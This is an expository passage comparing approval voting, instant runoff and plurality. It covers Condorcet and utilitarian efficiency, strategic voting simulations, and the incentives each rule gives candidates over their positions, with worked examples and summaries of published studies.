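Merrill and Darlington assume different thresholds for approving a candidate. Merrill's voters approve anyone they rate above their average rating, so a voter who rates three candidates 10, s and 0 approves the second if s is more than 5. Darlington's voters approve anyone rated more than three quarters of the way up from their lowest rating to their highest, so s must be more than 7.5. If voters in the centre example rate their second choices 6, Merrill's rule elects Centre and Darlington's elects Left.

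Approving more candidates doesn't always help the Condorcet winner. Suppose 55 voters rank Left, Centre, Right, 35 rank Right, Centre, Left, and 10 put Centre first. Left is the majority's favourite and so the Condorcet winner. Left wins if everyone approves one candidate, but Centre wins with 100 approvals if everyone approves two. In a simulation that assumes voters approve candidates readily, approval voting will elect Condorcet winners with few first preferences in some electorates, but majority favourites will lose in others. Its overall score therefore depends on how many of each kind of electorate the simulation generates.

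Condorcet efficiency also depends on the assumed preferences. *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections* (2021) calculates an efficiency of 78.6% for approval voting with five candidates, using a model where about 88% of elections have a Condorcet winner. In the paper's main model only 75% do, so the approval voting figure isn't directly comparable with those for the other rules.

### Finding the Condorcet winner behind approval ballots

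Approval ballots don't record how voters rank the candidates, so they don't show directly whether the winner would beat every rival. Researchers could ask voters for rankings as they leave the polling station, much as the French teams asked for approval ballots, though people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. They could also fit a statistical model that infers rankings from the sets of names people mark, but the answer then depends partly on the model. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* takes this approach to compare the winners in seven elections.

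Approval ballots alone can sometimes identify the Condorcet winner. If voters are sincere, anyone who marks X and not Y prefers X to Y, so X must beat Y whenever more than half of all ballots mark X without Y. In the March 2025 St. Louis primary, 68.2% of voters marked Cara Spencer. 59% marked her but not Tishaura Jones, 53% marked her but not Michael Butler, and 59% marked her but not Andrew Jones. Spencer was therefore the Condorcet winner among primary voters, whatever their full rankings were.

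The test works only for a candidate marked by well over half of voters. In 2021, 57.0% of voters marked Tishaura Jones, so she would have passed it against Spencer only if fewer than about 7% had marked both.

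## Utilitarian efficiency: which rule elects the candidate voters value most

The Condorcet winner isn't always the candidate voters value most, as the example of W and X showed. **Utilitarian efficiency** measures how well a rule does at electing the candidate with the highest total utility. Researchers take utilities from surveys, generate them by computer, or set them in a laboratory by paying people different amounts depending on who wins.

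### Three ways of scoring a winner

Suppose voters value three candidates at .62, .56 and .41 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean for the field is .53. Researchers score the winner in three main ways:

- **Share of elections.** They count how often the highest-value candidate wins.
- **Share of attainable value.** They divide the winner's advantage over the field's average by the best candidate's advantage over it. Merrill called this social utility efficiency, and later writers call it voter satisfaction efficiency.
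- **Bayesian regret.** They subtract the winner's value from the best candidate's.

| Winner's value | Best candidate elected? | Share of attainable value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| .62 | Yes | 100% | 0 |
| .56 | No | 33% | .06 |
| .41 | No | −133% | .21 |

Electing the second candidate gives a score of (.56 − .53) / (.62 − .53), or 33%. Electing the third gives a negative score, because voters would do better on average with a randomly chosen winner. Under the first measure, both results are equally bad.

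Over many elections, the share of attainable value equals 1 minus the ratio of the rule's average regret to the average regret from a random winner. Here a random winner has an expected regret of .62 − .53 = .09, so the share is 1 − .06/.09, again 33%.

Scores from different studies are easy to misread because some researchers divide the winner's total by the best candidate's total, which would give the second candidate 90% instead of 33%. Green-Armytage and colleagues tried both that version and the share of elections, and found too little difference between the results to publish both.

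### Elections built from survey ratings

Green-Armytage and colleagues applied the first measure to their three-candidate German contests, assuming that everyone voted sincerely and that approval voters followed the above-average rule.

| Rule | Contests in which the highest-rated politician won |
|---|---|
| Approval voting | 95.4% |
| Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise instant runoff | 95.2% |
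| Instant runoff | 94.5% |
| Plurality | 90.3% |
| First choice on one ballot drawn at random | 51.8% |

Approval voting leads instant runoff by 0.9 percentage points, or about one contest in 110. Instant runoff leads plurality by more than four times as much. The hybrid rule in the second row closes three quarters of the gap between approval voting and instant runoff, so most of that gap comes from contests in which instant runoff eliminates the Condorcet winner. The 126,637 contests reuse the same politicians in many combinations, so their number overstates the independent evidence.

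These scores assume sincere voting, which is less plausible, according to the paper, under rules that often reward insincerity. That caution applies more to approval voting than to instant runoff, which resisted manipulation much better in the same data.

The Mathematica study by Zhang and colleagues ranked plurality and instant runoff last of eight rules. It scored the rules on how well they resisted spoilers and on whether the winners were centrist, representative and preferred by a majority. None of those measures adds up voters' utilities, though a centrist winner will often have a high total utility. The study varied polarisation, the type of primary, the number of candidates and how many names voters ranked, but did not model strategic voting.

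The summary names only three of the eight rules: plurality, instant runoff and Copeland, which elects the candidate with the best record in one-on-one contests. It therefore doesn't show where approval voting ranks. It mainly contrasts rules that always elect a Condorcet winner with rules that may not, and approval voting belongs to the second group.

### Simulated voters and their front-runners

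The mathematician Warren Smith, who campaigns for range voting, has measured Bayesian regret in many simulations. The figures below come from *Why range voting is "uniquely best" among all common proposals* and are for elections with five candidates. The first two rows have 20 voters with random utilities, and the last two have 50 voters whose utilities depend on two issues. Lower regret is better.

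| Voters | Approval voting | Instant runoff | Plurality | Random winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random utilities, sincere | 0.206 | 0.323 | 0.486 | 1.502 |
| Random utilities, strategic | 0.316 | 0.915 | 0.915 | |
| Two issues, sincere | 0.165 | 0.238 | 0.379 | 1.005 |
| Two issues, strategic | 0.231 | 0.611 | 0.611 | |

Clay Shentrup's *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index* converts these regrets into shares of attainable value. With sincere voters and random utilities, approval voting gets 86%, instant runoff 78% and plurality 68%. With two issues, the figures are 84%, 76% and 62%. The order matches the German data, but the gap between approval voting and instant runoff is much wider here. Smith's elections have more candidates, and the two studies use different measures.

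With strategic voters, approval voting still gets 79% and 77% in the two kinds of electorate, but the same conversion gives instant runoff and plurality only 39% in both. Instant runoff and plurality have identical regrets to five decimal places, as they would if every voter put one of the same two front-runners first, because one of those candidates would then have a majority and win under either rule.

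The front-runners also seem to be picked without regard to popularity. Suppose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which reproduces the table's regret of 1.502 for a random winner. If 20 voters choose between two candidates picked at random, the winning margin averages 3.52 votes, and each voter's utilities for the two differ by a third of a point on average. The majority's choice is then worth 3.52 × ⅓ ÷ 2 = 0.587 points more than a random candidate. That leaves a regret of 1.502 − 0.587 = 0.915, which is the table's figure for strategic plurality and instant runoff.

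Smith's result for strategic voters therefore describes an electorate that treats two arbitrary candidates as the front-runners. Plurality and instant runoff then can't elect anyone else, but approval voting can, because voters may also approve other candidates. Real front-runners usually have substantial support, so the model probably exaggerates how much strategic voting harms plurality and instant runoff.

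The same assumption helps explain a broader finding. *Bayesian Regrets shown graphically* quotes an account of 144 of Smith's simulations in which "Every system produced less regret when the voters were honest". On Smith's site, *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters (Executive Summary)* addresses the objection that one side might vote more strategically than the other, and reports that range voting still had lower regret than instant runoff in such mixed electorates. This result may not hold for approval voting, which allows only two scores.

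The statistician Jameson Quinn gave simulated voters better information. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023) describe a later version of his model in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*. Voters and candidates form clusters on a varying number of issues. Strategic voters estimate each candidate's chances from an approval poll with some random error, so the front-runners are candidates whom many voters like.

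Quinn's simulations reverse part of Smith's finding. According to Equal Vote, an American group that promotes STAR voting, they showed plurality and approval voting electing more representative winners when voters were strategic than when they were honest, and instant runoff doing the opposite. Quinn's score for instant runoff fell from 92% of attainable value with honest voters to 79% with strategic ones. A plurality voter who abandons a minor candidate for a popular one reduces vote splitting. Instant runoff already transfers minor candidates' votes, so strategic voting has less room to improve its results.

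Smith and Quinn both favour rating methods. Quinn now advocates STAR, in which voters score candidates from 0 to 5 and the two with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff. Wolk and colleagues say that Quinn's early simulations came before the campaign for STAR, and that he had hoped they would support majority judgment, which is also a rating method. Measuring success by total ratings also favours range voting, which scored 100% with sincere voters in the German study because it adds up the same ratings that define the best candidate. Approval voting, as a two-score version of range voting, may share some of this advantage.

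### How strategic voting can raise a rule's score

*The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (Lehtinen, 2008) gives the most detailed account of why strategic voting might help. Lehtinen simulated 2,000 elections for each set of assumptions, each with 2,001 voters and three candidates. Sincere approval voters followed the above-average rule. Strategic voters estimated pivot probabilities from a slightly inaccurate signal of the candidates' support, much like a poll, and voted accordingly.

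Lehtinen counted how often each rule elected the candidate voters valued most. Approval voting did so often whether voters were sincere or strategic, while plurality did so much more often when they were strategic. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022) reports that the rate under plurality rose from about 35% with sincere voters to as much as 95% with strategic ones.

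The 35% depends a lot on the electorate. In the set-ups where plurality gained most, each order of preference was equally likely, so first choices divided almost evenly. Lehtinen made the voters who ranked x second like x a lot, and those who ranked y second like y only a little. That gave x the highest total, but sincere plurality ignores second choices, so it elected x about as often as chance would. In the German data, first choices are a much better guide to overall ratings. Sincere plurality elected the best candidate in 90% of those contests, which left far less room to improve.

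Strategic voters are more likely to vote for their second choice when they like that candidate strongly. In one of Lehtinen's approval elections, 87% of voters who ranked x second also approved x, against about 50% for z and 12% for y. If first choices divide evenly, about 62% of voters approve x, 50% approve z and 37% approve y. Lehtinen calls this effect *counterbalancing*. Under plurality, similar calculations lead more voters to abandon their favourite for x than for y.

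Plurality came close to approval voting in utilitarian efficiency only under two conditions. Voters needed some idea of how strongly others felt, and they had to stay with their favourite if the value they placed on their second choice was less than a fifth of the way from their last choice to their first. When voters had information only about first choices, some left a favourite who looked likely to lose for a second choice they barely preferred to their last. Approval voting scored high without either condition.

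Approval voting could also fail when voters were extremely confident in their information. They often saw no chance of affecting the result and marked only their favourite, so approval voting behaved like sincere plurality. Lehtinen regards that much confidence as unrealistic, since a poll of 1,000 people would leave voters with about 15 times as much uncertainty.

Strategic voting and second marks usually raised utilitarian efficiency but lowered Condorcet efficiency. Lehtinen argues that when the two standards conflict, the candidate voters value most should win, because voters show by their behaviour that the strength of their preferences matters. Someone who cares mainly about majority rule would count the same change as a loss.

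### Experiments and a single manipulator

Laboratory researchers can avoid inventing utilities by paying participants according to who wins. Anna Bassi ran elections with five voters and four candidates under plurality, approval voting and the Borda count. Ianovski and colleagues report that plurality produced the highest total payoffs but elected the Condorcet winner less often than the other two rules. Butler and Lin (2020) add in *Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System* that the participants were New York University students and that plurality was also less manipulable than approval voting.

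This is direct evidence against the simulations' ranking of approval voting above plurality. But the experiment mainly tested whether people reason by eliminating bad strategies step by step, so Bassi chose preferences for which that reasoning leads to a single prediction. Those cases may not resemble typical elections. With only five voters, each person also has a good chance of deciding the result.

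Approval voting did better in other experiments. Granić (2016), in *The problem of the divided majority*, compared the same three rules in repeated elections with a divided majority. Plurality produced less welfare when participants didn't know one another's preferences, while approval voting's results did not depend on that information. This fits Lehtinen's finding that plurality needs better-informed voters. *Voting for Compromises* reports three experiments with 5,820 participants, in which approval voting and the Borda count favoured equitable and efficient outcomes more than plurality or rank-order systems did.

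Ianovski and colleagues also ran their own simulations of small panels. In most of them, ten voters chose among 3 to 100 candidates, and one voter knew every other ballot and cast the one that produced the best outcome for themselves. They measured welfare by the winner's average rank and two measures that give more weight to the least satisfied voters. Manipulation usually lowered welfare. Plurality was one of the few rules under which manipulation consistently raised welfare, but plurality still ranked worst overall.

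The study did not cover instant runoff. Its version of approval voting required every voter to mark the same number of candidates. Marking half the field did very well when voters and candidates had positions in a space, because central candidates were in the top half of most voters' rankings. Marking only five candidates did poorly as the field grew, and its results moved closer to plurality's.

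Plurality did best where voters largely agreed, as in simulations based on figure-skating judges' rankings. Most judges ranked the same athlete first, and because plurality counts only first choices, one dishonest judge could do little to stop that athlete from winning. Ianovski and colleagues accept that a lone manipulator with full information is a poor model of a public election.

### Comparing one voter's utility with another's

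All of these scores except the rank-based ones depend on comparing utilities between voters. In the centre example with second choices rated 3, Centre leads Left by 475 to 439. If Left's supporters care enough more about the outcome than everyone else that each of their ratings should count 13% more, the two totals are level, and with any larger difference Left is the highest-value candidate. No ballot or survey can show whether they do care that much more.

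Green-Armytage and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far survey ratings are comparable between people, but their results indicate how much this matters. One of their rules stretches each respondent's ratings to run from 0 to 1 before adding them up, so that everyone's scale has the same length. It chose a different winner from the unadjusted ratings in 4.5% of the German contests. That is about five times the gap between approval voting and instant runoff, so someone who prefers equal scales can't use the German figures to tell which of the two does better. It is also about the size of plurality's deficit, though plurality also trails in studies that generate utilities quite differently.

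Lehtinen tested the assumption by stretching the utilities of voters who ranked x second and compressing those of voters who ranked y second, then doing the opposite. Each voter's ranking and relative preferences stayed the same. The scores changed, but strategic voting remained relatively beneficial, so moderate differences between voters don't overturn the result. Lehtinen rules out very large differences on the principle of one person, one vote, since nobody should count a hundred times as much as someone else in the total.

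### Where the order of the three rules changes

How approval voting ranks against instant runoff depends heavily on how many names approval voters mark. Wolk and colleagues set the approval threshold for their sincere voters 40% of the way from the average candidate to the favourite. A voter who rates the candidates 10, 6 and 0 therefore has a threshold of 7.2 and marks one name, instead of the two they would mark under the above-average rule.

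If voters in the centre example rate all second choices 6, the totals are 700 for Centre, 478 for Left and 422 for Right. The above-average rule elects Centre, which gives 100% of the attainable value. The higher threshold, plurality and instant runoff all elect Left, which gives −33%.

If the German respondents had all marked only their favourite, approval voting would have scored the same as plurality, about four points below instant runoff. Its lead over instant runoff under the above-average rule is less than a point, so it would probably disappear if a modest share of those who marked two names had marked one. In a three-candidate contest where second-choice ratings are spread evenly, about half of voters would mark two names under that rule. In the three-candidate St. Louis comptroller primary of 2025, nearly 80% marked only one. Many of those voters may have known little about the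 other candidates, and the primary led to a runoff, but the figure is a reason to doubt that real approval voters would mark as many names as the simulated ones.

The way researchers generate electorates affects the size of the gaps between rules more than plurality's position among them. Green-Armytage and colleagues compared 54 rules using six sources of preferences. The rules' efficiency scores were very similar in the German surveys, the American surveys and a spatial model with eight dimensions, with correlations between .95 and .99. Scores from a one-dimensional model, which they consider unrealistic for elections to office, correlated less closely with those three, at between .59 and .79.

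Assuming random utilities can also favour one type of rule. Apesteguia and colleagues proved in 2011 that if every voter's utility for every candidate is drawn independently from the same distribution, the ranked rule with the highest expected total utility is a positional one, which awards points by rank as Borda does. Green-Armytage and colleagues found that this result does not hold in the one-dimensional model, where all positional rules scored below rules that always elect the Condorcet winner. In all six sources, though, giving some points for second choices raised efficiency above plurality's.

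When voters are sincere, plurality does worse than instant runoff and approval voting in the German surveys and in both of Smith's electorates. Strategic voting can remove much of this difference, as it does in Lehtinen's simulations when voters are well informed. Bassi's five-voter elections are the only results here in which plurality beats approval voting on total value.

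## Candidate positioning: where each rule rewards a candidate for moving

Candidates choose what to promise, and the voting rule affects which promises help them win. Comparisons of winners usually treat candidates' positions as fixed, but a rule that produces a good winner from one set of candidates could still give them reasons to move away from what most voters want.

If voters are arranged on a line from left to right, the median voter is the one with half the electorate on each side. Under the **median voter theorem**, two candidates who care only about winning should both stand at the median if everyone votes for the nearer one. Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the median is 50. A candidate at 50 facing one at 60 gets everyone to the left of 55 and wins 55 to 45. The loser would have done better anywhere closer to 50. In 1929, the economist Harold Hotelling described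 a similar pull toward the middle between two shops on a main street.

### One of three candidates leaves the median

Now let three candidates, X, Y and Z, all stand at 50, each with a one-in-three chance of winning. X moves to 52. The 49% of voters to the right of 51 now like X best, and the other 51% like Y and Z equally and prefer both to X.

| Rule | X (at 52) | Y (at 50) | Z (at 50) | Winner |
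|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% | X |
| Instant runoff, first count | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% | |
| Instant runoff, final count | 49% | 51% | | Y |
| Approval voting | 49% | 51% | 51% | Y or Z |

Under plurality, X wins easily because Y and Z split the other 51% of voters. Under instant runoff, either Y or Z is eliminated (here Z, by a tie-break), and the other receives its ballots and wins. The approval row uses the above-average rule, so the 51% approve both Y and Z, and both finish ahead of X. Standing together at the median is therefore stable under instant runoff and approval voting, but not under plurality.

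The margins are thin, though. X would win the instant-runoff count if about 8% of Z's voters ranked nobody else. X would also win under approval voting if about 8% of the voters nearer to Y and Z marked only one of them, split evenly between the two. If X made a smaller move, even fewer such voters would be enough.

Under plurality the positions never settle. If Y responds by moving to 48, X and Y have 49% each and Z has 2%, although Z would beat either of them one on one. X and Y can then each gain by moving slightly back towards the middle, but a candidate who lands exactly on 50 splits the central vote with Z. *Policy Polarization and Strategic Candidacy in Elections under the Alternative Vote Rule* (Dellis, Gauthier-Belzile and Oak, 2015) reports that, with a fixed field of three or more candidates, instant runoff has an equilibrium where everyone stands at the median. Under plurality,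 as the political scientist Gary Cox showed, candidates cannot all settle at the same point.

Instant runoff can still reward a candidate for standing just off the median. Suppose two rivals stand at 50 and 55. A third candidate who joins the one at 50 splits the central vote and has an even chance of winning. At 49, the same candidate gets 49.5% of first choices, against 3% for the rival at 50 and 47.5% for the one at 55. The rival at 50 is eliminated, and the candidate at 49 wins the final count 52 to 48. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* cites simulations by Robinette (2023) in which candidates avoided the exact centre under instant runoff but converged on it under Condorcet methods. Under approval voting with the above-average rule, the candidate at 49 would lose to the one at 50, with about 52% approval to 53%, and the one at 55 would get 48%.

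### How large a group every candidate can ignore

Cox's papers of 1987 and 1990 were the first to compare these incentives systematically across voting rules. Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, explains them by where a candidate gains most from moving up one place in a voter's ranking. Under a best-rewarding rule, the gain is largest near the top of the ranking. Plurality is the extreme case, since only the move from second to first earns a vote. Under a worst-punishing rule, the gain is largest near the bottom. The extreme case is negative voting, where each voter votes against one candidate. Best-rewarding rules encourage candidates to spread out, and worst-punishing rules encourage them to bunch together.

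Cox measured this with a **threshold of diversity**. Suppose there are two positions, Left and Right, and all K candidates stand at Right. The threshold is the largest share of Left-preferring voters whom every candidate can safely ignore. If each ballot gives a fixed set of points, from 1 for the favourite down to 0 for the last choice, the threshold is the average number of points a ballot gives per candidate. A lone candidate who moves to Left gets one point from each Left voter and none from anyone else, so if the share of Left voters is below that average, the candidates who stayed at Right must be ahead.

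Under plurality, a ballot gives each of K candidates an average of 1/K points, and a lone candidate at Left can win with any share of voters above that average. This is just over a third with three candidates and just over a tenth with ten. Under negative voting the average is (K − 1)/K, so with ten candidates all of them could ignore a group of up to 90% of voters. Myerson concludes that an average of a half is ideal, because below it a candidate whom most voters oppose can win, and above it every candidate may ignore what the majority wants.

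A similar calculation gives the thresholds for the other two rules. Under instant runoff with complete rankings, ballots for the candidates at Right transfer among those candidates until one holds them all, so the candidate at Left needs more than half the votes. Under approval voting, the threshold depends on how many names people mark. With three candidates, it is a third if everyone marks one, a half if they mark everyone they rate above average, and two thirds if they mark all but one. The claim that approval voting draws candidates to the centre therefore relies on voters marking an intermediate number of names.

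These thresholds assume that voters see all the candidates as serious contenders, which they often don't under plurality. If strategic voting reduces a race to two serious candidates, the threshold for those two rises to a half. Plurality's pull away from the centre should therefore be strongest where three or more strong candidates stay in the race, as in a crowded primary.

Under plurality, two front-runners can do better by staying at the extremes than by moving towards the centre. Weber describes a race in which voters regard two candidates at opposite ends of the spectrum as the only contenders, so nobody wants to waste a vote on the moderate candidates. If either front-runner moves inwards, their supporters may see it as a betrayal and expect one another to switch to a moderate, which makes switching rational.

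Cox argued in 1985 that in a three-candidate race under approval voting, at least one candidate will take the median position and be the expected winner. Myerson and Weber later extended this to any number of candidates. They looked for sets of positions where no outsider could become a likely winner by moving, and where any likely winner who moved would risk losing or sharing the lead with more rivals. Under approval voting, the likely winner in every such set stands at the median. Their result applies when voters act strategically and positions lie on a single line.

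### Promises to favoured groups

Candidates can also compete by promising benefits to particular groups. Myerson (1993), in *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*, leaves ideology out of the model. Voters are alike, and each candidate can promise an average of one unit per voter. A candidate may promise some voters more than others, but no promise can be negative. Voters sincerely prefer whoever promises them most.

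Suppose two of three candidates promise every voter one unit. The third can afford to promise 2.9 units to 34% of voters and nothing to the rest. Under plurality the third candidate wins, with 34% against 33% for each of the others. Under instant runoff the remaining 66% of ballots end up with one rival, and under approval voting those voters approve both rivals, so the third candidate loses. To win under either of these two rules, that candidate would need to favour more than half the electorate, at less than two units each.

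All candidates would soon start favouring groups, so the model's solution is a distribution of promises that no candidate could improve on. Under plurality with K candidates, a promise of x units must then win a voter's support with probability x/K. If some size of promise won more votes per unit than another, candidates would shift their spending to it. With two candidates, promises range evenly from 0 to 2 units, and each candidate promises half the voters less than an equal share. That proportion is 58% with three candidates and 77% with ten. With ten, each candidate promises half the electorate less than a fiftieth of an equal share.

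The calculation shows that crowded plurality elections encourage narrow appeals even when voters have no ideological disagreements. Real candidates can't target benefits this precisely, and real voters do differ in their views.

### When anyone can decide to run

The models so far fix the number of candidates, but letting voters mark or rank several names also changes who has reason to run. *Multiple Votes, Multiple Candidacies and Polarization* (Dellis and Oak, 2013) studies this with a citizen-candidate model. Any citizen in a pool can run at a cost, and the winner carries out the policy they like best, since nobody would believe a promise to do anything else. Candidates can't change their positions, so the question is which positions attract someone to run.

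In one example, a community elects someone to set a tax rate between 0% and 100%. Half the voters want a rate below 50% and half want a higher one, with their ideal rates concentrated between 40% and 60%. A voter's loss grows with the square of the distance between the tax rate and the voter's ideal. There are potential candidates at 50% and at two positions equally far on either side. Two opposing camps can be the only ones in the race as long as no centrist would gain by entering. The further apart the camps are, the more voters a centrist would attract.

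Dellis and Oak calculate the limits for plurality and for a rule that requires each voter to mark exactly two names. The rest of the table comes from applying their conditions to the other rules.

| Rule | How people vote | Furthest apart the camps can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | For the nearest candidate | 30% and 70% |
| Instant runoff | By nearness | 30% and 70% |
| Two compulsory marks | For the nearest two | 22% and 78% |
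| Approval voting | Voters on each side mark only their own camp, and central voters mark the centrist and the nearer camp | about 10% and 90% |
| Approval voting | For everyone above average | about 36% and 64% |

When voters must mark two candidates, each camp runs two, because a second candidate no longer splits its vote. The extra candidates take marks that might have gone to a centrist. They also receive second marks from central voters, so the centrist needs more support to win than under plurality.

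Approval voting appears at both extremes of the table, depending on how voters mark their ballots. In the case less favourable to a centrist, central voters also mark the camps' candidates, but the camps' supporters don't mark the centrist. Each camp's candidates then have marks from half the electorate, so a centrist can win only if more than half of voters are closest to the centre. Under the above-average rule, everyone marks the centrist, and only the cost of running discourages one from entering.

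Dellis and Oak treat how people would vote as an empirical question. They cite earlier research suggesting that more ideological voters are reluctant to mark centrist candidates. The marks in the 2025 St. Louis primary also look more like the less favourable case, although a runoff followed.

Approval voting can allow more polarisation than plurality when voters are sincere but less when they are strategic, largely because strategic voting removes plurality's limit on how far apart the camps can stand. Plurality voters who expect a centrist to lose won't vote for one, so the two camps can stand as far apart as they like. Under approval voting, central voters can approve the centrist without weakening their vote against the camp they like less, so the camps in the example still can't go beyond about 10% and 90%.

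Neither plurality nor instant runoff gives a camp a reason to run a second candidate. Under plurality the second candidate would split the camp's vote, while under instant runoff they would only lengthen the count, at a cost. Dellis and colleagues show that instant runoff never allows more polarisation than plurality in their model and sometimes allows less. Suppose a centrist would get 35% of first choices, against 40% for the left camp and 25% for the right. The centrist would lose under plurality, but under instant runoff the right-wing candidate is eliminated first and the centrist wins on transferred votes.

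If voters are spread symmetrically around the median, the two camps are the same size. The centrist then needs more than a third of first choices under either rule, and the advantage of instant runoff disappears. The tax example is symmetrical, so its first two rows match.

Much of this assumes that candidates cannot change their positions. Dellis and Oak support that assumption with a 2004 study of the US House by Lee, Moretti and Butler, but acknowledge that if candidates could commit to other policies, only policies near the median would survive under plurality. The results also require that winning office, apart from the policy it brings, be worth less than about twice the cost of running, and ambitious politicians probably value it more than that.

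### When ranked ballots reward a bigger base

Buisseret and Prato (2022), in *Politics Transformed?*, argue that instant runoff gives some candidates a reason to narrow their appeal, although its advocates often say that candidates must broaden it to win second choices. Voters always vote in the models above, but in this one they stay at home if no candidate appeals to them enough, and they rank only the candidates who do. A candidate can therefore gain by exciting loyal supporters as well as by winning over moderates.

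In one model, a majority of voters consists of candidate A's loyal base, candidate B's smaller loyal base, and a group of moderates between them. A third candidate, C, has only a minority of voters, but a larger base than A or B. A and B each decide whether to appeal to their base or to the moderates, without knowing which of them the moderates will prefer.

Under plurality, A needs the moderates' votes to beat C. If they will support A, A appeals to whichever group would add more turnout, which means the moderates if they outnumber A's base. Under instant runoff, A first needs to finish ahead of B, and can then collect second choices from B's voters. Suppose, in round numbers that are not from the paper, that C has 40 votes. A appeals to the base and gets 28 votes, while B gets 26 from B's own base and the moderates. Under plurality, A loses to C by 12 votes. Under instant runoff, B is eliminated,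 and A wins if 13 of B's 26 voters ranked A second and none ranked C second.

This strategy works best when A's base is much larger than B's, loyal supporters feel strongly about their candidate, and other voters are not very engaged. Buisseret and Prato point out that reformers most want ranked ballots where partisan attachments are strong and engagement is low. But the condition for the strategy to work is hard to meet, because when moderates lean neither way, A's base has to outvote B's base and the moderates combined.

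B, by contrast, has fewer loyal supporters and needs second choices from A's voters and moderates to beat C, so B's incentive to appeal to moderates is at least as strong under instant runoff as under plurality. The overall effect on policy therefore depends on whether A or B wins. The model does not cover approval voting.

### Which voters are worth courting

*Candidate Incentive Distributions* measures how much a candidate gains from pleasing each kind of voter. Ogren simulated electorates of 72 voters with clustered opinions and, for each candidate, sorted the voters into 24 groups from the most hostile to the most favourable. He then made one group like the candidate slightly more or slightly less, and recorded how often that changed whether the candidate won. An average voter scores 1, so a group scoring 2 is twice as valuable to court as the average.

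Suppose a voter ranks C first, A second and B third, and B takes a new position that persuades the voter to prefer B to A. Under plurality, B gains nothing, because the voter still votes for C. Under instant runoff, B gains the voter's ballot if C is eliminated before A and B. Under approval voting, the voter might start approving B, or might stop approving A because B is now more appealing.

With five candidates and sincere voters, the most hostile voters scored close to zero under plurality, and the most valuable voters already liked the candidate a good deal. Under instant runoff, the most hostile group scored 0.31, and voters in the more favourable half were worth nearly three times as much on average as those in the less favourable half. Under approval voting, the most valuable voters had a middling opinion of the candidate, but candidates could make smaller but real gains among voters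 at both extremes.

Ogren also reduced each distribution to one number, which measures how far it is from an equal value for every voter. A score of zero means that all voters are equally worth courting. A rule would score .25 if the half of voters who like a candidate more were all equally valuable and the other half had no value.

| Rule | 3 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | .178 | .287 |
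| Instant runoff | .114 | .172 |
| Approval voting | below .114 | below .172 |
| STAR | .080 | .028 |

Plurality, instant runoff and approval voting all became less even with more candidates, while STAR became more even. The approval figures are upper limits, since Ogren ranks approval voting as more even than instant runoff for every number of candidates.

The differences between the rules shrank a lot when voters considered who could win. Candidates then had much stronger reasons to court opposing voters under plurality and instant runoff, since those voters may settle for a candidate who could win. Ogren notes that the simulation probably understates how much plurality candidates need their base, because it ignores the value of doing well in polls. Approval voting would match plurality if everyone marked only a favourite.

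Appealing to voters in the middle doesn't always mean taking moderate positions. Ogren cites research finding that many Americans who call themselves moderate hold views as extreme as those of partisans and don't reward compromise. He expects switching to instant runoff to have modest effects in the United States, though he says they may be larger in Alaska, which has more genuine moderates.

### Campaigns after a change of rule

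*The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (2024) notes that the argument that instant runoff has a moderating effect has mostly relied on how candidates campaign. The American research on this measures tone more than policy. Ogren cites three studies comparing campaigns under instant runoff and plurality: a 2016 survey of voters' impressions, a 2020 analysis of the language in mayoral debates, and a 2021 analysis of candidates' communications. All three found more civil or positive campaigning under instant runoff.

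Candidates can campaign more politely without changing their policy positions. Cities choose whether to adopt ranked ballots, and those that do may differ from the others in ways that also affect campaigns. Ogren adds that less negative campaigning does not necessarily reduce hostility between groups, because attacks on another party are far more likely to deepen divisions than attacks within a party.

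The evidence from countries with ethnic divisions is more dramatic. Papua New Guinea switched from instant runoff to plurality in 1975, and an anthropologist later described much stronger local polarisation. By 1997, over half the seats went to candidates with less than 20% of the vote. In 2002 the country introduced a version of instant runoff in which voters rank three candidates, and electoral violence fell. Fiji's first instant-runoff election led to a military coup. In its second, moderate parties won far fewer seats than their share of first preferences would suggest, and more votes transferred from moderates to extremists than the other way.

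Ogren's distributions may explain why the two countries differed. Many small groups compete in Papua New Guinea, so a candidate who courts moderately favourable voters has to look beyond a single group. Fiji has two main ethnic groups, so most of the voters worth courting are in the candidate's own group. Fiji also let people vote for a party's preset ranking instead of their own, which made party leaders' deals more important. Both countries changed in many other ways over the same years, so neither case isolates the effect of the voting rule.

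Approval voting has a much shorter record. The sponsor of North Dakota's ban on approval voting complained that the method favoured "vanilla" candidates. That fits Cox's theory, but we can't tell from the complaint whether the candidates had moved, different people had decided to run, or voters had chosen differently from the same kind of field.

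## Moderate winners: which candidates each rule picks from a fixed field

A voting rule can produce moderate winners by giving candidates a reason to move towards the middle, or by picking the more central of the candidates already running. A rule may do one well and the other badly. Ogren says in *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, for example, that knowing which voters are worth courting does not directly tell us where the winners will stand. This section looks only at the second effect, so it assumes that no candidate moves, enters or withdraws.

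### Three rules, three winners

Voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, so the median is at .50. Candidates stand at .30, .45 and .75, and every voter prefers nearer candidates.

| | .30 | .45 | .75 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 37.5% | 22.5% | 40% | .75 |
| Instant runoff, final count | 52.5% | | 47.5% | .30 |
| Approval voting, above-average rule | 45% | 67.5% | 43.75% | .45 |
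| Distance from the median | .20 | .05 | .25 | |

The candidate at .45 would beat either rival one on one but is eliminated first under instant runoff, an outcome called a centre squeeze. Approval voting elects this candidate because every voter to the left of .675 approves of them. If every voter approves of only one candidate, approval voting elects the candidate at .75, as plurality does. If only the supporters of .45 limit themselves to one approval, their candidate needs a second approval from about 23% of the other voters to win.

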